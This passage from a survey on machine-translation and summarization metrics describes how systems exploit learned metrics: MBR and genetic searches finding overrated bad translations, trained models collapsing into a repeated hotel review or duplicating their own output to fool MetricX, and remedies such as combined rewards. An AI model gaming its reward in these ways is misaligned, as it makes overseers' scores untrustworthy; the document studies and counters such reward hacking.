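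The full stop shows that BERTScore can give a high score to text with no meaning. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to prefer metrics such as BERTScore and BLEURT to word overlap because they account for meaning, and that advice is still reasonable for ordinary summaries. *References Matter* tested how much the ranking of systems changes when a different human summary serves as the reference. On 100 news articles, the average correlation between rankings was 0.51 for ROUGE-1 and 0.79 for BERTScore.

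Reiter (2026) raises a more basic objection in *NLG Evaluation*, that comparing a text with a human reference makes little sense if the text may be better than the reference. Some evidence suggests this already happens. When three graduate students rated summaries of 48 documents for *References Matter*, they typically scored summaries by language models higher than those by human writers.

*A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) proposes combining the two metrics by taking the harmonic mean of ROUGE-2 and BERTScore. The full stop would then score zero, because its ROUGE-2 score is zero. The combined metric would be less effective against the joined string. If the harmonic mean is calculated from the average scores on CNN/DailyMail, the version with runs of three or more words would score 0.33, compared with 0.35 for SimCLS and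 0.32 for PNBERT, and would beat three of the six real summarizers.

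## Searching for bad translations that COMET rates highly

Mu and Lim's strings of symbols were obviously bad summaries. Researchers in two studies looked for less obvious failures in COMET, the translation metric trained on human ratings. They left the translation system unchanged and searched many possible translations of each sentence for the one that COMET scored highest. That translation could be good or bad, so they needed a way to judge its quality.

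### Choosing among a system's own translations

A translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. Ordinary decoding looks for the most probable one, usually with beam search, which builds the translation piece by piece and keeps only a few of the most probable beginnings at each step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead draws a set T of translations at random, in line with their probabilities, and picks the one that is most similar to the whole set. A metric M measures the similarity, and the sampled translations take the place of human references:

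t* = the t in T that maximizes (1/|T|) × Σ M(c, t, s), summed over every s in T.

Here c is the source sentence, and M(c, t, s) is the score of translation t when s serves as the reference.

Suppose a system produces three translations and we compare them using ROUGE-1. Each translation's average leaves out its comparison with itself, which would add the same amount to all three.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
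|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Green left the band in 1970 | – | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| B: Green left the band in 1980 | 0.83 | – | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| C: Green quit the group in 1970 | 0.67 | 0.50 | – | 0.58 |

A wins, partly because it has the same year as C. If the metric ignored numbers, A and B would tie at 0.80, and B could win despite its wrong year.

### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) found in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that COMET makes this kind of mistake. They trained systems to translate between German and English and drew 100 translations for each of about 1,000 news sentences in each direction. Then they compared the translations selected using COMET with those selected using chrF++, a metric that counts shared runs of characters and words. The years in the toy example come from one of their sentences,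 where the translation selected using chrF++ had the correct year, 1970, and the one selected using COMET had 1980. In several cases, the translation selected using COMET had a wrong number or name even though most of the sampled translations had the right one.

To measure how common this was, they used a program to extract the numbers from each source sentence and its translation, then compared the two sets using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For people's names, they compared the translation with a human reference. They tested two versions of COMET, from 2020 and 2021.

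| Translation | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

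The program also flags harmless differences, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked every number mismatch in the MBR translations by hand. About 3 percent of all numbers were false alarms for every metric. Real errors made up 4.4 percent with BLEU, 4.6 percent with chrF++, 7.2 percent with COMET 2020 and 16.6 percent with COMET 2021.

A wrong year is an error even if the sentence reads well, but these counts don't show that COMET's choices were worse overall, since they may have been better in other ways.

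Some of the errors may also come from using machine translations as references, which COMET was not designed for. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead picked the sampled translation closest to two human translations, COMET 2021's scores for numbers rose to 91.4 and 86.0, so the unusual references caused much of its poor result. COMET 2020's scores changed by less than half a point.

### How little a wrong digit costs

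In a second test, they changed one detail of the human translation and measured the drop in its average COMET 2020 score against the 100 samples. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average and changing a name by 0.068, but changing a random noun lowered it by 0.232. When they altered the beam search output and compared it with human references, the drops were larger but in the same order, at 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360.

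Most of these edits changed a single character. This usually misspells a noun but turns a number into another valid number, so the comparison may exaggerate COMET's insensitivity to numbers. Replacing whole words is a fairer test, and it gave the same order. In translations into English, a different noun lowered the COMET score by 0.320, a different name by 0.122 and a different number by 0.064. BLEU, which treats all words alike, penalized wrong numbers and names more than wrong nouns.

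Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to correct COMET by retraining it. They added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names to the 640,000 original examples, and labeled each with a human rating minus a fixed penalty. With the largest penalty, 0.8, the average drop in score for a wrong number grew from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly more than the drop for a wrong noun. The retrained metric agreed with human ratings of whole systems as well as the original did.

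MBR decoding with the retrained metric still chose too many wrong numbers. Its F1 scores rose to 92.7 and 90.2, but BLEU did better in both translation directions. The retrained metric also still penalized replacing a single digit less than changing a letter in a noun. The new training data included no swaps of whole names, and the penalty for those grew much less than the penalty for misspelled names, which suggests that the metric mostly learned the specific errors in its training data. Adding more synthetic data did not help. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model underlying COMET represents different numbers, and different rare names, in very similar ways, which is hard to undo with further training.

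### Breeding new translations

MBR decoding can choose only from what the translation system produces, so it can't find errors that the system never makes. Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, used a genetic algorithm to create new translations from existing ones. They applied it to 150 Czech news sentences, translated into English, as follows:

1. The translation system produces 20 translations by beam search and 20 by random sampling. The program copies each one 50 times, which gives a population of 2,000.
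2. Each translation becomes a list of tokens, which serve as its genes. An empty slot follows every token, so that the algorithm can add a word by filling a slot or delete one by emptying it.
3. To select parents, the program compares each translation with two others picked at random, and keeps whichever of the three has the highest metric score.
4. In crossover, a pair of parents exchange everything after a random point in the list. This happens to one pair in ten.
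5. In mutation, each token has a 1/l chance of being replaced by a random one, where l is the length of the list. Additions and deletions are a tenth as likely.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 for 300 generations and returns the translation with the highest score.

The slowest version took five days on one graphics processor, which is why the test set is so small. When Jon and Bojar searched for flaws in a metric, they let mutations use any word from a full English word list, and they gave the human reference translation to any metric that uses one.

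Unlike wrong numbers, the errors this search produces can take any form, so no simple program can count them. Jon and Bojar used a second metric as the check. Write O for the metric that the search optimizes, H for a held-out metric that plays no part in the search, t₀ for the original translation and t₁ for the new one. They call t₁ adversarial if

O(t₁) > O(t₀) + 0.001 and H(t₁) < H(t₀) − 0.001.

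Their held-out metric for this test was UniTE, which a different team from COMET's had developed. They compared the standard COMET from 2020 with a reference-free version from the same year:

| Metric optimized | Its score rose | Its score rose and UniTE's fell |
|---|---|---|
| COMET with reference | 85% | 38% |
| Reference-free COMET | 99% | 95% |
| BLEU | 100% | 75% |

These shares are a poor measure of how bad the new translations are. UniTE's average score for the original translations was 0.30, so a fall of 0.001 is negligible. The change in the average is a better measure. Optimizing reference-free COMET lowered it to −0.33, while optimizing standard COMET raised it to 0.47.

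That comparison favours the standard version, because its search could move towards the human reference, which UniTE also uses. But in another run, Jon and Bojar withheld the human reference and had COMET compare each candidate with the system's original translations, as in MBR decoding. UniTE's average was then 0.34, still higher than at the start. Reference-free COMET does seem much easier to fool, and a likely reason is that it doesn't compare the candidate with a sensible English sentence.

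The examples show the difference:

| Metric optimized | Original translation | New translation | Metric's score | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-free COMET | Model was killed by chef. | Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier | 0.28 → 0.64 | 0.70 → −1.22 |
| Reference-free COMET | It is intimate. | Npaktos intimate | 0.64 → 0.81 | 1.05 → −0.17 |
| COMET with reference | We didn't believe it would be so well received. | The same, but with "didn" for "didn't" and "be Absolute" for "would be so" | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.81 → 0.11 |
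| COMET with reference | Martin Ráž went on a bike tour of Moray with his friends. | The same, but with "in Christiania" for "of Moray" | 0.83 → 0.95 | 0.58 → 0.07 |

Reference-free COMET gave high scores to rare words and invented names, and the search usually removed the punctuation. Standard COMET had milder flaws, including high scores for translations with wrong names, which Amrhein and Sennrich had already found.

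In another experiment, Jon and Bojar started the search from 40 versions of a message urging the reader to invest in a company and send money to its bank account. For 13 of the 150 sentences, the search found a version that reference-free COMET scored higher than the system's real translation. The message has nothing to do with the source sentences, so these are certain errors, and confirming them required no held-out metric. In the published examples, however, the real translation always scored below zero, far under the average of 0.25, so the message mostly beat translations that COMET already rated as poor.

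*Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (Jon, 2024) summarizes later work in which the two researchers added the held-out metric to the search objective with a small negative weight. This rewards translations on which the two metrics disagree, much as AdvEval does with its judge. When they attacked BLEURT this way, the search overwhelmingly chose strings from the word list that are not English words.

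### Optimizing several metrics at once

The same algorithm can be used to look for better translations. Jon and Bojar ran it without the human reference and compared the results with those of MBR decoding, using UniTE to judge them. Optimizing COMET alone improved 23 percent of the sentences and made 32 percent worse. Optimizing the sum of COMET, reference-free COMET and BLEU improved 43 percent and made 35 percent worse. An error that raises one score often lowers another, so fewer errors raise the sum.

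Whether the combined search improves on MBR decoding depends on the held-out metric. It scored higher on UniTE, but lower on BLEURT and on a small version of COMET. For the 2023 WMT contest, the researchers used the algorithm to modify the output of two other systems. According to Jon, people rated the modified translations slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Held-out metrics compared with human ratings

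A held-out metric has the same limits as AdvEval's judge. It misses any weakness it shares with the metric under attack, and its own mistakes can make a harmless change look like a serious error.

The bicycle tour may be an example of such a harmless change. In the Czech sentence, the friends toured Moravia, so "Moray", an area of Scotland, was already wrong. Replacing it with "Christiania" swapped one wrong place for another, yet UniTE's score fell from 0.58 to 0.07.

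Shared weaknesses are probably the greater problem. Two of the four held-out metrics that Jon and Bojar used across their experiments were versions of COMET. One of these, COMET 2021, chose wrong numbers even more often than COMET 2020 in Amrhein and Sennrich's study, so it would be a poor check on whether a search had exploited COMET 2020's tolerance of wrong numbers. Jon and Bojar acknowledge that the held-out metrics are not fully independent because their designs and training data are similar. They trusted UniTE most, partly because a separate team developed it.

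In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) compared held-out metrics with human judgments. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to choose among them. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs.

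Choosing with a single metric generally did not improve on greedy decoding, and in some cases the raters found the results significantly worse. Other metrics often reported an improvement anyway. People rated the translations chosen by MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, below the greedy ones, while the automatic scores, averaged over 14 language pairs, were as follows:

| Metric | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
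|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

A researcher using COMET22 or BLEURT as the held-out metric would have reached the same verdict as the raters, but using XCOMET-XXL or CometKiwi23-XXL would have led to the opposite verdict. ChrF scores also matched the raters' verdict, but ChrF penalizes any wording that differs from the reference, so its scores tend to fall whenever a learned metric is used to choose the translations.

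In one Chinese passage, a buyer asks whether an item has been shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, which the rater marked as a serious error. XCOMET-XXL gave it a perfect 1.000, and MetricX also scored it better than the greedy translation. These two metrics come from different developers, so metrics built by separate teams can make the same error. COMET22 and CometKiwi23-XXL scored the mistranslation lower.

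Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency, and that because modern language models are already fluent, choosing translations this way now only makes them less accurate. Their own result relies on one rater per translation, and it may not apply to other translation systems because they tested only Gemini.

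Newer metrics can also overrate translations that nobody optimized. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) studies translations of social media posts. In 29 percent of the paper's validation samples, XCOMET gave a score above 0.7 to a translation that people rated 1 or lower, on a scale where translations without errors averaged 2.3.

### Metric interference

A developer who uses MBR decoding to improve a system isn't trying to attack the metric, but the effect on the metric's scores can be similar. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference, which they define as using the same metric, or related ones, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. It can also arise when developers use a metric to select a system's training data, although the paper found weaker distortion in that case.

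They had a translation model, Tower-v2-7B, produce 20 English-to-Chinese translations per sentence, and chose among them with different metrics:

| Method of choosing | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 |

Each learned metric gave its highest score to the translations selected using that metric. A gain of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90 percent of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule no longer holds when COMET is used to select the translations. Using language-model judges instead did not avoid the problem, because their own scores rose while those of the translation metrics fell.

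Averages don't show where the distortion occurs, but scores for individual sentences do. When Pombal and colleagues replaced the model with one ten times larger, a real improvement, COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70 percent of sentences. When they used COMET to choose translations instead, COMET's score rose while chrF's fell for about a third of sentences. Choosing with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in a similar but weaker way, so a metric related to the one used for choosing is still biased, though somewhat less.

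Choosing translations by their COMET scores can distort a ranking of systems. In the 2024 WMT contest, a version of Tower that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human judges.

### Remedies

The most promising remedy is to choose translations with several metrics. In one of Kovacs and colleagues' methods, each metric ranks the 128 translations, and the method picks the one with the best average rank. Raters found the translations chosen by the best combination of metrics significantly better than those from greedy decoding, and this combination beat all the other methods in five of the six language pairs. This is stronger evidence than Jon and Bojar's similar result, which relied on held-out metrics. However, the automatic scores are still not trustworthy, because the metrics used to choose a translation still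 overrate it.

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the scores instead. Their method, MintAdjust, learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. It trains on translations that COMET had no part in choosing, because the relationship between the metrics should still be normal there. It then replaces the inflated COMET scores with its predictions. The method needs no human ratings, but the other metrics may be inflated too.

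Pombal and colleagues tested MintAdjust on the 2024 contest, measuring how well it matched human comparisons between the Tower system and its rivals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.828, the same as uncorrected COMET. Among the strongest systems, it scored 0.685 and COMET scored 0.678. Using only reference-based metrics and training on translations from all the other systems raised the overall score to 0.866, but they compared these variants on the same contest data, so part of the best one's lead may be due to chance. Switching to a different metric, which is the usual advice, did not help, as MetricX scored 0.822 and XCOMET scored 0.820.

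Contest organizers now rely on people for the final decision. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the automatic scores for the 2025 contest in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They warned that these scores might favour systems that use a metric to choose their output, and said that human evaluation would replace the scores.

Researchers who study decoding still often evaluate translations with the same metric they used to choose them. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) studied how much translations improve as the number of candidates grows to 1,024. Their main MBR experiments used COMET-22 both to choose the translations and to score them, and they name metric interference as a limitation. At 128 candidates, about 60 percent of sentences had reached at least 95 percent of their total gain. Without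 human ratings, it is hard to tell how much of that gain comes from better translation and how much from a better fit to COMET.

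## Training translation systems on a metric until it fails

Developers can use a metric's scores to train a translation system. Unlike searching for translations that COMET overrates, this changes the system itself. If the metric overrates some kind of bad translation, the system may learn to produce it, even though nobody set out to attack the metric.

### Minimum risk training

A neural translation system normally learns to predict each word of a human translation from the source sentence and the words before it. This method, maximum likelihood training, never scores the system's own translations, but minimum risk training does. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) adapted it from older statistical systems.

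For each source sentence c with reference r, the system produces a set T of candidate translations, and a metric M scores them. Training then adjusts the system to minimize the risk, which is the negative of the expected score:

Risk = − Σ Q(t | c) × M(c, t, r), summed over every t in T.

Q is the system's own probability for each candidate, rescaled so that the probabilities in T add up to 1:

Q(t | c) = P(t | c)^α / Σ P(s | c)^α, summed over every s in T.

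A small α evens out the differences between probable and improbable candidates. Shen and colleagues used 0.005, with about 100 candidates per sentence.

They illustrate the method with three candidates that score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. If the system gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the risk is −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.83. In general, training makes candidates that score above the set's average more probable and the others less probable, so it is in effect a black-box search for whatever the metric rewards.

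Training a translation system on a metric can be useful. When Shen and colleagues trained on BLEU, scores on Chinese-to-English test sets rose by up to 7.2 points. Two people compared 100 of the new translations with the old ones, without knowing which was which, and preferred the new translation in just over half of the cases and the old one in about a quarter.

Learned metrics can also work as training signals. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) tested whether training on BLEURT would improve translations or produce meaningless text that fooled the metric. They trained systems that translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English, using a method that compares the best and worst of ten candidate translations. BLEURT scores rose by more than 10 percent for every language and BLEU scores fell, but people found that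 the new translations tended to convey more of the source. A drop in BLEU therefore doesn't prove that translations have become worse.

### The hotel review

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training to look for flaws in metrics. They built systems that translate German, Chinese and Finnish to and from English. After ordinary training, they trained each system further on one of six metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE. They then recorded how much every metric had changed when the optimized one peaked.

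The table shows the results for BLEURT and COMET, as percentage changes from the start of minimum risk training:

| Direction | Training on BLEURT: BLEURT | Training on BLEURT: BLEU | Training on COMET: COMET | Training on COMET: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0 | −100.0 | +13.4 | −14.8 |
| English–Chinese | +29.0 | −96.8 | +7.0 | −5.9 |
| English–Finnish | +2.2 | −51.2 | +2.0 | −12.2 |
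| German–English | +0.4 | −1.3 | +7.4 | −5.1 |
| Chinese–English | +1.7 | −7.1 | +16.5 | −7.1 |
| Finnish–English | +0.3 | −3.7 | +1.5 | −2.6 |

Training on BLEURT did little damage to translations into English, which fits Shu and colleagues' results. From English into German, however, the system stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and staff twice and contains the nonsense word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". Another 386 outputs differed from this review only in one capital letter, so the two versions made up 36 percent of the output.

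BLEURT scored the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". By comparison, the best English-to-German system at the 2022 WMT contest averaged 0.78 (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*). Like the single full stop that gets an undeservedly high BERTScore, the review scores well against almost any reference.

Nobody had to rate these outputs to see that they were wrong, because one sentence can't be the correct translation of 689 different ones. Entropy also measures the overall loss of variety. The system's output had an entropy of 6.58 bits, the same as choosing evenly among about 96 sentences. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, close to the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

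BARTScore did even worse as a training signal. BLEU fell by at least 98 percent in five of the six directions. From German into English, the two most common outputs were just the word "Mallorca!" repeated, and together they appeared 278 times.

COMET stayed fairly stable. Training on it lowered BLEU by 3 to 15 percent and BERTScore by at most 3 percent, and raised UniTE in every translation direction. Yan and colleagues suggest that COMET and UniTE may be more robust, but warn that metrics can share flaws that this test doesn't reveal. The rise in UniTE is weak evidence for COMET because both metrics build on the same pre-trained language model. The COMET and BLEURT training runs also differed in length. For English to German, COMET peaked after 550 steps, while BLEURT kept rising for 5,750.

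### Two proposed causes

Yan and colleagues blame the hotel review partly on repetitive training data. The English–German data contains many hotel reviews with almost the same wording, such as "The room was clean and comfortable," which makes it easy for a translation system to produce another one. They suggest that BLEURT fails to penalize such sentences because its own training data comes from similar sources.

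The first half of this explanation is plausible, but the second half is only a guess. The German-to-English system learned from the same reviews with the languages reversed, and it didn't collapse when trained on BLEURT. The reviews may explain why the English-to-German system arrived at a hotel sentence, but not why BLEURT rewarded it. Retraining BLEURT without such reviews would test the guess directly.

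The other proposed cause is the way a metric calculates its score. BARTScore gives high scores to text that a language model finds probable, and repeated words are easy to predict. Strings of common phrases similarly get good perplexity scores from GPT-2. Yan and colleagues also trained a system on only the recall part of BARTScore, which measures how probable the reference is given the candidate. The system learned an ending that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. This supports their explanation, because changing the formula changed which flaw the system learned to exploit.

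### Keeping the system close to the reference

Yan and colleagues tried two remedies on the English-to-German system. The first was to keep some ordinary training in the objective:

Loss = λ × risk + (1 − λ) × likelihood loss.

The likelihood loss is high when the system gives a low probability to the words of the human translation. A system that outputs a hotel review for every input therefore has a high loss, no matter how high the review's BLEURT score is. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed steady and scores on the learned metrics rose.

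The second remedy was to train on two metrics together, so that a bad translation had to score well on both. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse. The pairing with COMET also raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 percent without lowering BLEU. With either pair, the entropy of the output returned to 11.55 bits, so the repeated sentences had disappeared.

The remedies clearly stopped the system from producing hotel reviews. They may also have improved its translations, but the only evidence for that comes from other metrics.

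### How a rare error takes over

He, Wang and colleagues trained translation systems on metrics that don't need reference translations, so they could use untranslated text. For each sentence, a system wrote eight translations and was then trained on the one the metric scored highest. They then repeated the process with new sentences.

The metric sometimes scored bad translations above correct ones. In one Chinese-to-English example, it gave 2.84 to the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". A version that added five invented rules for drinking scored 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English scored 4.58.

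Errors like these were rare at first but could surge late in training. Suppose 1 percent of a system's translations contain an error that always gets the highest metric score. If the highest-scoring of eight candidates is chosen for each sentence, about 8 percent of the chosen translations will contain the error. If the system learns to make the error that often, the share rises to 47 percent in the next round and 99 percent in the one after. Real systems change more slowly, but selection still favors the error in every round.

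The worst collapse was in a system for Ukrainian, Czech and English. Its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, mainly because it often translated into the wrong language. Yet its COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6, so a developer who checked only COMET would have thought the system had improved. COMET was a held-out metric and used human references, but it seems to have the same weakness as the reference-free version used in training.

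Zhiwei He and colleagues fixed this by ruling out translations that were in the wrong language or implausibly long or short for the source. With this filter, the same system's BLEURT score rose to 65.9. In a separate test, professional translators compared another system's translations between English and Chinese from before and after filtered training. They judged the new translation at least as good in 92.5 percent of cases into Chinese and 87.3 percent into English.

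### Mending the holes in MetricX and xCOMET

Newer reference-free metrics have similar flaws. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to try to improve translation for languages with few human translations to learn from. The model wrote eight translations of each sentence, and training made those with above-average scores, known as rewards, more probable, much as in minimum risk training.

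One of their examples is an English sentence about USA Gymnastics that the model should have translated into Chinese. MetricX, which they report on a scale from −25 to 0, gave good scores to all of these outputs:

| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause at the end | −2.05 |

The other metric, xCOMET, gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100. A model could also earn a perfect score by copying the source sentence.

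A small model learned to exploit a stranger flaw by writing its translation twice. MetricX works with or without a reference, and it receives the source, the candidate and any reference joined as one text. The second copy therefore served as a reference that the first copy matched perfectly. The small model eventually did this in every case, but larger models did not.

To counter these flaws, Liu and colleagues built a reward with three parts: a language check, the MetricX score and a measure of word alignment. It is

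−25, if the output is in the wrong language;

MetricX + 20 × F, otherwise.

F measures how well the words of the translation match those of the source. A multilingual language model turns every word into a vector, and a program pairs source and translated words with similar vectors. Dividing the number of pairs by the length of the translation gives precision, which falls if the translation adds content. Dividing it by the length of the source gives recall, which falls if the translation leaves something out. F is the harmonic mean of the two. Copied source words would match perfectly, so a language detector first masks any passages of the translation that aren't in the target language.

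They tested the parts of this reward on LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open multilingual model. The table shows spBLEU, a version of BLEU designed to work across many languages, averaged over 1,414 translation directions.

| Reward used in training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 17.3 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 13.0 |
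| All three parts | 4.4% | 65.2 | 19.5 |
| Human translations | 0% | 62.0 | – |

Training on MetricX alone ruined the model. The language check fixed the most obvious problem, but the model still added content, which made its translations about 27 percent longer than the human ones. Word alignment brought the length close to normal.

xCOMET did not detect this last improvement. Even after Liu and colleagues changed it to give the lowest possible score to output in the wrong language, it slightly preferred the model trained without word alignment, by 71.9 to 71.3. They relied on spBLEU to decide how much weight word alignment should get, partly because training on one neural metric can inflate the scores of others.

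Comparisons with the original model support the full reward. Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge with access to human references, raised the average score from 57.3 to 67.0. People compared the two models' translations in two of the directions, without a fixed order that could reveal which was which:

| Direction | New model better | Equal | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani–Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
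| English–Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

These ratings show a real improvement in both directions, but not how much of it came from word alignment, because the raters didn't compare the full reward with the version without word alignment.

### Retraining the reward model

Liu and colleagues had to identify each flaw before they could correct it. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead kept retraining the reward model as the translation system changed. They worked at Bilibili, a Chinese video company, and wanted to translate conversational subtitles into English.

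Li and colleagues first tried a fixed reward model, trained to distinguish strong translations by GPT-4o from weaker ones by Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. It was right 99.5 percent of the time. But when they trained Qwen on its scores, Qwen began adding lines that weren't in the source. The reward kept rising, while GPT-4o's ratings of the translations improved at first and then got worse. They explain that the reward model's only examples of weak translations came from the original Qwen. As Qwen changed, it made new kinds of errors that the reward model hadn't been trained to detect.

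RIVAL alternates between two steps. The reward model learns to widen the gap between its scores for strong translations and for Qwen's latest ones, with some older ones mixed in. Qwen then learns to close that gap. If R is the reward model's score, the two sides compete over

average R(Qwen's translations) − average R(strong translations).

Qwen tries to raise this number, and the reward model tries to lower it.

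Li and colleagues label the reward model's training data by assuming that the strong translation is always better than Qwen's. This saves the cost of human ratings and is reasonable at the start, but it becomes less safe as Qwen improves. They remove pairs that are too similar, but two good translations can use very different words.

Retraining helped with subtitles, but not in every round. GPT-4o gave Qwen's translations an average rating of 3.26 after the first round, 3.68 after the second and 3.53 after the third. GPT-4o had also written the strong translations, so its ratings may partly reflect how closely Qwen had come to resemble it.

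To make training more stable, Li and colleagues had the reward model also learn to predict a translation's BLEU score. They tested this on WMT data. These are the results from English into Chinese:

| | BLEU, rounds 1 to 3 | CometKiwi, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without BLEU prediction | 33.3, 31.7, 30.1 | 69.6, 70.8, 71.9 |
| With BLEU prediction | 34.8, 38.6, 39.4 | 69.1, 69.7, 72.6 |

Without BLEU prediction, the two metrics moved in opposite directions. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the system was finding good translations with different wording. Shu and colleagues' human ratings show that this is possible, but a system exploiting a flaw in CometKiwi could produce the same pattern.

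In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the same pattern was a sign of metric gaming. When they rewarded a translation model only for its COMET or CometKiwi score, BLEU fell quickly as the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. COMET is therefore less safe as a training signal than Yan and colleagues' results suggest. When they added BLEU to the COMET reward, both scores rose.

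BLEU is bad at ranking good translations against each other, but it gives scores near zero to hotel reviews, copied text and output in the wrong language. It is therefore useful alongside a learned metric in training, though it would be a poor choice for the final evaluation. Ye and colleagues nevertheless measure quality by averaging BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, and the first two are also in their reward, so metric interference may have inflated their reported gains.

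### Reward models and metrics as one kind of tool

A metric becomes a reward model as soon as developers train on its scores. Gehrmann argues that the two are basically the same kind of tool, since both estimate how good people would find generated text. Metrics usually cover one task, while reward models have to cover many, including whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request.

Separate research communities have largely developed metrics and reward models. Gehrmann analysed the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10 percent of citations were to work in the other field, whereas almost 40 percent of those in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models. These figures are approximate because they rely on finding words such as "metric", "reward" or "policy" in a cited paper's title or abstract.

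Gehrmann's test of CometKiwi shows what this separation can lead researchers to miss. The difficult pairs came from RewardBench-M, a benchmark for reward models. The RewardBench-M paper concluded that such pairs call for more sophisticated methods, but it hadn't tested an existing translation metric. In Gehrmann's test, CometKiwi beat GPT-4o at judging translations into Chinese but not into English, and it came within a point of the best language model on translations into German. These mixed results are a better reason to test metrics as reward models than to replace one with the other.

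The test also doesn't cover what happens during training. CometKiwi did well at choosing between ordinary translations, but Ye and colleagues' model learned to exploit it. Gehrmann notes a similar problem with reward models in general. Their benchmark results often fail to predict the quality of models trained with them.

According to Gehrmann, reward-model researchers could borrow clear definitions of quality from metrics research. They could also check whether the size of a score difference means anything, instead of only counting how often a model picks the better text. Metrics researchers could learn to replace outdated tools sooner. Both fields need better tests for features that raise a score without improving the text, such as length or a confident tone.

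However, Gehrmann doesn't want the fields to merge because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If everyone trained and evaluated systems with the same few tools, nobody would have an independent way to notice when those tools failed.

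## Adding empty sentences to raise factual-consistency scores

Anyone can exploit metrics that check summaries for factual errors by adding the same few words to every summary, whereas finding the flaws in BLEURT and MetricX took long training runs. Ramprasad and Wallace found in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024; revised version presented at NeurIPS 2025) that adding phrases such as "the document discusses" raises scores on most of the metrics they tested.

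### What the metrics check

A summary is factually consistent if its source supports everything in it. This is different from being true. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, note that a summary with correct background information that isn't in the source is accurate but inconsistent. Consistency metrics of this kind are reference-free. Ramprasad and Wallace tested several kinds:

- QuestEval generates questions from the summary and the source, answers them with each text, and checks whether the answers match.
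- SummaC-Conv uses an inference model to check whether the summary follows from the source.
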